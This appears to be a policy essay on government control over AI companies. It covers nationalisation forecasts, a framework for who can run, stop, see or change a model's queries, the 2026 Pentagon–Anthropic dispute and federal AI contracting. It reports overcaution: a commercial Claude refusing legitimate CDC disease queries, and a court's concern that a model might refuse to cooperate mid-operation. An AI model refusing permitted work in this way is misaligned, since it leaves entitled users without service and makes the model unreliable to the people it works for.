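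Kalshi's criterion is the shortest. According to PredictMarketCap, a site that follows prediction markets, the question resolves yes if the US government takes "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030. "Operational control" suggests daily management, which the national accounts do not require for control, so the criterion might not cover a government that held a majority of the shares but never interfered. But "any private AI company or project" could include a small start-up or a single product.

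Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* defines "functional control" to include direct management and operational control, but also the power to override the board and executives on core business decisions or on the development or deployment of models. Having that power appears to be enough, even if the government never uses it. The answer is no if government oversight stays limited to regulatory compliance, investigations or ordinary enforcement of laws and contracts. The June order is hard to classify under these rules. Officials overrode Anthropic on who could use its models, which looks like a decision about deployment, but they did so through an export regulation, which looks like regulatory compliance. The answer is probably no, since the company's management otherwise stayed in charge, though one can argue it either way.

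### Why the probabilities differ

Two more questions are broadly worded. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* asks whether the federal government will assume "ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory, and Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any company or project. Another two Metaculus questions are about the group that develops the first AGI. *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) asks whether that group will be part of a government project, and a companion question asks whether it will be part of a nationalised organisation.

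| Question | Deadline or condition | Probability | When, and how many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney: government-led project | AIR-10 first developed in the US by end of 2035 | 34% | 2025, 11 participants |
| Manifold: any frontier AI company, soft | by 1 January 2030 | 78% | September 2025, 9 traders |
| Manifold: any frontier AI company, hard | by 1 January 2030 | 47% | September 2025, 9 traders |
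| Manifold: OpenAI, soft | by 1 January 2030 | 49% | September 2025, 9 traders |
| Manifold: OpenAI, hard | by 1 January 2030 | 21% | September 2025, 9 traders |
| Manifold: managerial authority over OpenAI | before 2030 | 21% | February 2026, 88 traders |
| Manifold: managerial authority over Anthropic | before 2030 | 22% | September 2024, 7 traders |
| Manifold: functional control of Anthropic | by end of 2027 | 14% | April 2026, 4 traders |
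| Manifold: ownership or control of a major laboratory | before 2029 | 23% | September 2025, 9 traders |
| Manifold: first nationalisation, in the media's sense | 2030 | 31% | January 2025, 3 traders |
| PredictMarketCap, for Kalshi: operational control | before 2030 | 37% | 18 March 2026 |
| Metaculus: control of any US company or project | before 2029 | 20% | November 2025, 82 forecasters |
| Metaculus: first AGI from a government project | whenever AGI arrives | 10% | February 2025, 90 forecasters |
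| Metaculus: first AGI from a nationalised organisation | whenever AGI arrives | 12% | December 2024, 69 forecasters |

The checklist market gives the cleanest comparison of hard and soft nationalisation, because the same people forecast both at the same time for the same deadline. For OpenAI, they put the probability of hard nationalisation at 21% and soft nationalisation at 49%. The choice of company mattered about as much, since the probability of hard nationalisation was 21% for OpenAI alone but 47% for any frontier company. A probability of "nationalisation" is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't specify the form and the companies.

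The market's 47% and the IAPS workshop's 4% for nationalisation are forecasts of different events. The market covers a takeover of any frontier company at any time before 2030, while the workshop's category requires a takeover of one company halfway through the project that produces the first AIR-10. The workshop's figure, unlike the market's, is also conditional on AIR-10 first appearing in the United States by 2035. The two groups may still have disagreed about how likely governments are to seize companies, but we can't work out by how much from these figures.

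Tests with equal probabilities may also differ in what they count. OpenAI's probability was 21% on both Manifold tests, but only the one about managerial authority counts a copied model, and only the hard checklist would clearly count a majority shareholding that the government did not use. The two figures are also five months apart.

Different deadlines and conditions explain other gaps between the forecasts. The market that follows the media's language gave probabilities of 10% for 2026, 20% for 2027 and 31% for 2028 under the same definition. The AGI questions on Metaculus have no near deadline and concern only whoever develops AGI first. If a government took over every American developer a year after the first AGI, the answers to those questions would not change, but most of the other questions in the table would be settled.

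Differences between the forecasters probably account for the rest. Kalshi's question is worded similarly to the broad Metaculus one, and its deadline is only a year later, yet its probability was almost twice as high. The extra year seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. An earlier Metaculus forecast, from 58 forecasters, was 23%. Kalshi's price moved more abruptly. According to Octagon AI, a site that analyses such markets, the price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April 2026, returned to 43% two days later for no identified reason, and later stood at 40%. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts.

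Several of the Manifold prices are even less well supported. If the five entries for hard nationalisation in the checklist market were independent, their prices would imply a probability of about 80% that the government takes at least one company, but traders put it at 47%. They may have expected the government to take several companies together or none, which would be reasonable. With only nine traders, it is also possible that nobody checked whether the prices were consistent. The two AGI questions on Metaculus have a similar inconsistency. A nationalised organisation would ordinarily be a kind of government project, but forecasters gave it the higher probability. The gap is only two points, which is too small to mean much when the forecasts came from different groups two months apart.

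## Who decides which queries a model runs?

Most of the forecasters' criteria concern who owns or directs an AI company. But a model's work consists of answering queries, so a government could use a model for state work every day without owning or directing the company. Control over queries includes the power to make a query run and the power to stop it, and different parties often hold these powers. Tracing a single query is the easiest way to find out who holds each one.

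### The path of one query

Suppose an analyst at a US defence agency asks a model to read 400 foreign messages and list everyone they mention.

A government user needs an account on a network that carries the model, and a clearance too for secret material. On its own networks, the government decides who gets these and which data a system may handle. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* describes an arrangement that put Anthropic's Claude inside the software of Palantir, a defence contractor, on Amazon's cloud, at a security level that allows information up to "secret". Agencies can also withdraw access. In early 2026, during the government's dispute with Anthropic, the federal personnel office blocked its staff from using Claude and the Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's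 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The contract then limits what she may ask. Anthropic wrote its first exceptions for selected agencies in 2024 (*Expanding access to Claude for government*), and its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) confirms that it may still tailor restrictions for government customers. By January 2026 its terms for the Department of War allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so her query was permitted. They also allowed offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The court described these terms as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

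Whoever built the application usually adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives with each of the analyst's queries. The instructions might be to answer only from certain files or to decline questions on certain subjects. The builder could be the agency, the AI company or a contractor in between, and the analyst may never see the prompt.

Separate programs called safety classifiers may check the query or the answer for forbidden content. On the commercial version of Claude, they work in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

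The query also needs chips to run on, so whoever runs the data centre can move it up the queue or effectively refuse it by leaving it there indefinitely. An agency can reserve capacity by contract. It can also buy its own machines and set its own priorities, but then it can run only as many queries as those machines can handle.

A model may refuse a query because its developer trained it to decline some requests. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so it carries over to any copy of the model. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. The refusals resulted from a general decision Anthropic had made during training, which suited this customer badly, and not from anyone at the company reviewing the prompts and blocking them.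 Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

The department can keep records of its queries to Claude Gov, and a contractor that hosts the model might be able to as well, but Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official's claim that an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir whether the military had used Claude in a raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations. If the official was right, the question suggests that Anthropic could not check for itself.

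An analyst who repeats a query a month later may reach a different model. On an ordinary cloud service, the company can replace the model whenever its contracts allow. Claude Gov changes only when Anthropic trains a complete replacement. The department and the cloud providers test that replacement before the department's staff can use it, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests.

Finally, someone may be able to switch the service off. Anthropic switched off two commercial models in June 2026, after the Commerce Department's order. But the company said in a federal appeals court filing that it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has already deployed (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). The district court later treated this as undisputed.

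### Four questions

These steps come down to four questions about any copy of a model:

- Who can cause a query to run without asking anyone?
- Who can stop it?
- Who can see it?
- Who can change the model that answers it?

"Without asking anyone" has to mean that nobody else can refuse. An ordinary chatbot user doesn't ask permission for each question, but the company could block any of them, so the user doesn't decide alone whether a query runs.

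The answers should describe what each party can actually do and note the contractual limits alongside. If the department ran a forbidden query on Claude Gov, the query would finish within seconds or minutes. Anthropic could complain, sue or withhold the next model only afterwards, if it found out at all, and a lawsuit would take months.

The government's query control over a copy is then full, shared or nominal:

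- **Full:** the government can run any query, and nobody outside it can block one or change the model without its consent.
- **Shared:** the government and someone else each hold a power over queries that the other can't override.
- **Nominal:** the government can send queries, but someone else can refuse them, change the model and end the service, and the government can't prevent any of this.

A government has no control over which queries a model runs if it can neither send queries nor stop anyone else's. If it can only stop other people's queries, as the Commerce Department could in June, it has a share of that control.

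These definitions don't include the ability to see queries, because someone who can only watch can't stop anything. But seeing queries makes other powers usable, since a company that reads them can discover a breach of contract instead of having to trust its customer. It can also make a government less willing to use the model, because few intelligence agencies would want a supplier to know what they were asking about.

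Trained refusals are harder to classify. The government can't "run any query" if the model refuses some of them. But once the weights are on someone else's machines, the developer can't turn refusals on or off as it pleases. A refusal is then more like a defect or a safety catch in a tool that the buyer tested before accepting. The government has full control in a useful sense if it can retrain or replace the model, but less control if it depends on the developer to remove the refusal.

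The courts have not settled how much this matters. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic's products. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an active operation, whatever its developer intended. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic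 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

That ruling concerned the risk of relying on a supplier, a broader question than who controls today's queries. On the facts before the district court, Anthropic can update the model only by offering a new one, which the department may decline. This still gives Anthropic some influence, because tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, and a customer who declines every new model will soon be using an old one. But Anthropic cannot use this power to stop a query on the copy already running.

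### Three kinds of hosting

An agency can use a model through a company's ordinary cloud service, through a cloud reserved for government or classified work, or on its own machines. The ordinary service gives the agency nominal control. The agency decides what its staff may ask, but the company's safeguards can detect and sometimes block a query, and the company can alter or withdraw the model. The CDC was in roughly this position in 2025.

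A classified cloud sometimes puts the government in charge of a model, but two arrangements with the Department of War gave the developers very different powers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's only role in deploying Claude Gov was to provide the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model.

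OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, describes nearly the opposite arrangement. The department could use the models for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud. OpenAI would run the safety software itself and keep "full discretion" over it, including classifiers that it would update and use to verify that the department respected OpenAI's limits. Its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers would also take part. OpenAI would not supply models without safety training or put any on "edge devices", meaning machines in the field such as drones. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

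OpenAI could also terminate the contract if the department broke its terms. Because OpenAI runs part of the system, it has some technical power to back that threat, which Anthropic lacked. On this account, either side could stop a query and neither could be certain of running one alone, so they shared control of queries. The department could still keep any user off its networks. But OpenAI wrote the account to defend a controversial deal, and did not specify who keeps the logs or whether a classifier would block a query or only flag it. If the classifiers could only flag queries, OpenAI would have less power to stop an individual query than its account suggests.

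OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. If a guardrail is a limit that the supplier can enforce, more guardrails give the government less control over which queries the model runs.

A third party, such as a cloud company, often hosts the model. The host could presumably stop a query by turning off the machines, and it may hold the logs. If it acts only on the department's instructions, its powers add to the government's. If it can apply its own policies to classified customers, it has its own veto, which may not appear in a contract between the government and the developer.

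The clearest case of full government control is a model whose weights are on the government's own machines. A ministry that runs an open-weight model in a disconnected data centre keeps the logs and can retrain the model, and the developer may not know that the copy exists. A government can have similar control over a closed model if the developer hands over the weights, although the contract may forbid retraining. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had deployed models at the US National Laboratories and on classified networks. Whether a laboratory's machines count as the government's depends partly on who runs the laboratory.

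| Arrangement | Can run a query alone | Can stop it | Can see it | Can change the model | Government's query control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Claude, used by an agency | The company | The company; the agency for its own staff | The agency; the company at least through its safeguards | The company | Nominal |
| OpenAI's models in a classified cloud | Probably neither side | Probably both sides | The department; OpenAI at least enough to check its limits | OpenAI | Shared |
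| Claude Gov on a partner's platform | The department, apart from trained refusals | The department, and perhaps the host | The department, and perhaps the host | Anthropic offers a new model and the department accepts or declines it | Close to full |
| Open-weight model on a ministry's machines | The ministry | The ministry | The ministry | The ministry | Full |

### Other copies of the same model

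Each row of the table describes one copy or service. The Department of War could have nearly full control of Claude Gov while Anthropic answered millions of other people's queries on commercial Claude without consulting the government. When the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered customers' use of Claude only when it was a direct part of their contracts with the department. This was the company's own reading of a measure against it, but it shows that much of a model's use can fall outside an arrangement with one customer.

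Exclusivity therefore needs a separate score. A simple one would record who else can run the same model: nobody, the developer alone, a group of approved users, or anyone with enough chips. One score can be high while the other is low. A ministry with an open-weight model has full query control but no exclusivity. A government that bars a company from serving a model to others, but has no access itself, makes the model more exclusive without gaining the ability to run queries.

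The developer's own copy is the easiest to overlook. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "internal deployment" for making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some to be used only internally. A government could fully control the best model on the market while the company used a better one to design its successor. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little public information exists about how companies use models internally, so outsiders would struggle to fill in this part of the exclusivity score.

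Custom versions also make exclusive use harder to score. Claude Gov consists of dedicated models for national-security users, so the government might have exclusive use of one version while closely related models are sold generally. Whether that counts as exclusive depends on the purpose of the assessment. The state's version is all that matters for judging what the state might do with a model, but judging whether it can keep a capability from its rivals requires counting every model that has it.

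### Rules in place of approvals

The analyst sent one query, but she could give an agent the whole archive and let it decide what to look up. If the agent issued 5,000 queries overnight and a supervisor spent 30 seconds on each, the review would take almost 42 hours. Nobody will approve queries one by one at that rate, so someone will write rules in advance about which users may start an agent, which files and tools it may use, what it must not do, and when it has to stop and ask a person.

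When rules determine who can query a model, whoever can change them without asking anyone has most of the power over which queries it runs. Stix and colleagues recommend such rules for companies' internal systems, with access based on need and perhaps on security clearance. They also recommend a board and a team to oversee them. A government that wrote the access levels would decide about thousands of queries without reading any, but it would have no such power if it only received a copy of the levels.

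Approval of individual uses is now mainly for exceptions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, later declared that the company's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for an exception to one of their prohibitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions on operational decisions other than its usage policy. If the policy did require such a call, it would give Anthropic a veto over particular uses, and it would hardly be workable for an agent that needed an exception several times a minute.

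Someone also has to interpret the rules. OpenAI's amended contract provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". That is fairly clear when a person types each query, but less so when an agent follows a lead from a foreign archive into Americans' records, because no human chose that step. Anthropic had raised a similar worry in its own negotiations, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the company's classifiers might flag such a search, in which case the company would be at least partly interpreting the rule. With Claude Gov, the department would interpret it alone.

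For agents, the test should be who can set the standing rules and who can halt a run already under way. The power to halt a run is of little use unless someone is monitoring it, because an official cannot stop it in time if nobody reads the logs until the following week.

### What the test leaves out

A government's control over a model's queries is very weak evidence that it controls training, because holding a copy gives it no say over the next model. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition of a US-government-led project would exclude Claude Gov for this reason, even though the department has acquired a finished model. Control over training becomes more important with time, because nobody outside the government will improve a copy that only the government can access. The government may have to go back to the developer within a year and accept new terms.

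The test also doesn't distinguish a government from any other customer. A law firm that uses commercial Claude chooses its own questions, and the test rightly gives it nominal control. But a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has full query control over that copy, as a ministry would, and nobody would say the bank had taken over the model. A government's full control of one copy shows only that it can use that copy freely. Evidence of wider control would have to show that it can also decide about other people's queries, other copies or the next model.

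## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about control over use?

In early 2026, the US Department of War and Anthropic disagreed over two prohibitions in a contract. The department already had close to full control over the queries that its own copy of Claude ran, but it still barred Anthropic from its supply chain because of the dispute. Anthropic sued, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

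### The contract, the demand and the threats

The Pentagon and Anthropic worked together for more than a year with no recorded trouble. According to the August 2026 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department's digital and AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

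The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the demand general policy by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services.

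Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the work, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This is a claim about a product, which tests could support or refute and which might stop being true with a later model. On surveillance, the company argued mainly that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold ten million records about Americans that it never had the staff to read, and a model could read them all. This is largely a claim about what the law should say, and an AI company has less special authority on that than on its own model's error rate.

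Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and all the department's affiliates. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private industry, to force Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

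The district court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. They would also have had opposite effects on control, because the Defense Production Act would have given the government more power over Claude, while the designation meant giving Claude up.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. CTV News reported that no US company had publicly received this designation before.

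The two sides kept dealing with each other afterwards. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. On 5 March Amodei promised to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with support from engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it. In April, after a court had suspended the measures, news reports cited by the district court indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

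### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One law, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), gives federal agencies a similar power.

The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under FASCSA. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict, and thought the balance favoured the government.

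On 27 August the district court ruled mostly for Anthropic in its final judgment. It held that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. It also found that section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, did not apply to Anthropic, because a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is doing neither. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The judgment left the department free to choose another supplier and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

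The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority could distinguish the California ruling without rejecting it because FASCSA refers to "any person" where section 3252 refers to an adversary. The majority read FASCSA as allowing a supplier to be a supply-chain risk without hostile intent. Steptoe reports that the dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malice too.

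The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and a difference in statutory wording can't explain that. The district court attributed the government's action to the company's public statements. The appeals court, according to Mondaq, found no connection to Anthropic's advocacy and said that the company's refusal of a contract term had prompted the order. Both explanations fit the timing, because Anthropic refused the term and voiced its criticism at the same time. The department kept negotiating in March, and Anthropic had still not accepted the term when Michael wrote that a deal was close, which is some evidence for the district court's view.

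Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, but bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

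At the start of December 2026, a permanent injunction blocked the section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remained in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Claude only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

### What "all lawful uses" permits

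Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon may use a model for anything that the Constitution, statutes and binding regulations allow, even if the supplier objects on safety or ethical grounds. The Pentagon's own lawyers initially decide whether a use is lawful. Courts can review that decision only if someone with a right to sue finds out about it, which will be rare for classified work. The limits can also change while the contract stays the same, if Congress amends a law or the executive reinterprets one.

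OpenAI announced its own deal with the department on 27 February, the day of the deadline. The company said it had accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept several protections.

| | Anthropic's terms, January 2026 | The department's demand | OpenAI's agreement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Many, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | Anything lawful | Anything lawful, through the cloud only |
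| Remaining limits | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Those in law | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no models on machines in the field |
| Who applies them | The department, with complaint or termination by Anthropic afterwards | The department's lawyers, and sometimes a court | The department and OpenAI |
| Means of enforcement | Contract | Law | Contract, OpenAI's classifiers and its security-cleared staff |

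OpenAI's terms gave the department more control over use than Anthropic's did, but OpenAI may have given less control in practice because it had its own classifiers in place. A government concerned only with control over queries might have preferred Anthropic's terms.

There are a few possible reasons why it didn't. Officials may have cared most about the principle that lawful use is theirs to decide, which OpenAI accepted and Anthropic did not. Government lawyers and contractors tend to obey contracts whether or not a filter forces them to, so an unenforceable prohibition could still have stopped real work. Or OpenAI's safeguards may be weaker than they sound. Amodei called them "safety theater" in an internal memo of 27 February, which the district court quoted from press coverage. The memo is thin evidence, because he wrote it within hours of losing the government's business and later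 apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI supplier, so it covers Google's contracts with the department. But a company that accepts the "all lawful uses" clause may or may not run its own classifiers, send its own staff or refuse to hand over the weights. We can't place Google's agreement in the table without knowing who operates the model and who can stop a query, which the clause doesn't specify.

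### Who should set the limits

An elected government answers to voters, legislators and courts for how it uses force and gathers intelligence, while a company answers mainly to its owners. If each supplier added its own prohibitions, the effective rules for a military operation would depend partly on which product an officer was using, and a company could change them when its contract came up for renewal. Hegseth described the problem as "unelected tech executives" trying to seize a veto.

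Another argument is operational and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, objected that the California judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. "Mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to argue about where it lies. The argument is stronger when there is no substitute, because a sole supplier's limits in effect bind the government until another product is ready. In March, The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* cited a Bloomberg report that Claude was then the only AI system operating in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

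Anthropic's side can accept that military decisions belong to the military and still deny that a company must sell its product for every lawful purpose. Amodei repeatedly said that the military should make such decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company that trained a model may know better than its customer where the model fails, much as an engine maker may know that an engine is unsafe above a certain altitude. At the appeals hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

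According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials argued in a brief of 20 October that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. They also warned that the government could lose access to advanced models. The signatories had served under presidents of both parties, though the best-known, such as Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, worked for Democratic ones.

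These positions are compatible if the government can buy from another company and the company can lose one customer without losing the rest. The government then decides what it does, and the company decides what it sells. Each side went further than that. Anthropic wanted its terms to bind a copy already on the department's systems, which is more than declining a sale, though software licences often restrict use this way. The department was free to buy elsewhere, but it also tried to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

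The comparison with an engine maker also supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic's main objection to surveillance would be stronger if Claude worked perfectly as a surveillance tool. The company would then be refusing for moral or political reasons. Private firms are ordinarily free to do that, but such a refusal is harder to present as technical advice to a customer.

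### What follows for definitions of control

Anthropic's limits were a veto on paper, as Hegseth said, but they let the company refuse only classes of query that the contract named in advance. The department ran everything else without consulting the company. A right to approve each operation would have been much stronger. In his risk assessment, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking that right, but the district court found no evidence of this beyond the usage policy itself.

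A description of who controls use should therefore list the classes of query separately. For Claude Gov, the department controlled nearly all of them in contract and in practice, and two more in practice only. Those two classes would look negligible if measured by number of queries, but might not if measured by what was at stake. This is a difficulty for any test based on whether the government makes at least half of the important decisions.

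The dispute also shows that the power to punish a company differs from the power to make it provide a service. Any large customer can punish a supplier by leaving, and the government could also label the company a security risk and direct its contractors to remove the product. None of these measures let officials run queries they could not run before, and carrying out the threat would have reduced the department's own access to Claude.

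The government never tested whether it had a legal basis to compel Anthropic to provide its services. Hegseth mentioned the Defense Production Act but used a different law. His announcement that Anthropic "will continue" to provide its services for up to six months reads like an order, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful. But since Anthropic had already offered to continue, no court had to decide whether the government could have forced it to.

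The ban on all business with military contractors came closest to wider control, because it affected queries made by others, not just the government's own. A defence contractor that used Claude for its payroll would have had to stop. The district court treated the ban as an exercise of sovereign power, different in kind from a customer's choice of supplier. The ban was still only negative control, and the government eventually conceded that it had no authority to impose it.

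Under most of the existing definitions, the government did not control Anthropic or its models at any point in the dispute. The government did not make the decisions about training, so the case did not meet the first condition of the test for a US-government-led project. It also did not direct the company, which kept its position despite losing the contract. A few changes to the facts would have altered at least part of that classification.

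If Hegseth had invoked the Defense Production Act and the courts had upheld an order to supply Claude without limits, the government would have gained the power to take a finished model on its own terms, which is positive control over one copy. That would count heavily in a test concerned with compulsion, such as the market on whether the government takes managerial authority over Anthropic, but forcing a company to sell a model is far less than managing the company.

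Anthropic could instead have accepted the clause voluntarily. The department would then have had the same freedom to run queries as under a compulsory order, but hardly anyone would have called it nationalisation. A test of query control gives the same result in both cases, so anyone using one has to record separately whether the company agreed and whether it could have withstood the consequences of refusing.

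Anthropic and the Pentagon would have shared control over queries if Anthropic had run Claude Gov on its own machines with a classifier that blocked the two prohibited uses. OpenAI's account of its own agreement suggests a similar arrangement.

The ban on contractors' dealings would be harder to classify if it had survived and Anthropic had given in to save its business. One concession under pressure doesn't show that a government directs a company, because powerful customers often win concessions. But if officials had then made further demands about whom to serve or what to train next, and Anthropic had complied each time for fear of another ban, the government could have come to direct the company comprehensively without owning a share. An observer would have to examine a series of decisions to see this, since no single contract or order would show it.

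The appeals court was worried about Anthropic's influence through training. A contract could address this directly by letting the department specify how Anthropic trains the next version, or reject that version and order changes. If the government also had a copy of the finished model, it would be close to meeting both conditions for a government-led project, even with the two prohibitions still in place.

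## When does a contractor's work count as government control?

Governments get much of their AI from contractors, private bodies that do work under an agreement and employ their own staff. Some of these agreements give officials little more control than any paying customer has. Others could let officials decide when a company trains a model, take the finished weights and control every use of them. So calling a company a contractor doesn't tell us which kind of agreement it signed.

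### Three ways to hire an AI company

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model that translates rare languages. It could buy access to a model that a company already sells, pay a company to build one to the agency's specification, or hold the weights itself and hire a company's staff to run them.

| | Finished service | Model built to specification | Contractor's staff run the agency's model |
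|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts and stops the work? | The company decides on training; the agency decides only on its own use | The agency starts the work by paying for it and can end the contract; the company may be able to carry on with its own money | The agency |
| Who keeps the weights? | The company | Whoever the contract names, possibly both | The agency |
| Who answers queries? | The company, behind its own safeguards | The agency if it gets a working copy, otherwise the company | The contractor's staff, on the agency's instructions |

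A finished service gives the agency the least control. The Pentagon's purchasing rules (DFARS) supplement the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal purchases. In its codified text, DFARS's *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights* requires officials to buy commercial software under the licence the seller customarily offers the public. The government gets only the rights in that licence. Officials may negotiate for more, but they can't require the seller to agree.

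The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, proposed stronger contract terms for AI in March 2026. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the draft would have let the government use a system for any lawful government purpose during the contract. The vendor's own policies could not have been grounds for the system to refuse a request, but the vendor would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights. The draft would probably have made companies switch off some filters for government users but left in place refusals that came from training.

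Industry objected that the draft was too broad, and GSA issued a final clause on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that the vendor must supply an audit trail and a summary of the steps an agent records. Officials can therefore see and stop more of what a model does for them, but the clause gives them no say in its training.

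The agency's contract may be with a company that builds another developer's model into its own product. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that such a contractor may have to meet GSA's requirements without controlling the model. If the developer then changes the model, the agency can hold the contractor to its promises, but the contractor may be unable to keep them.

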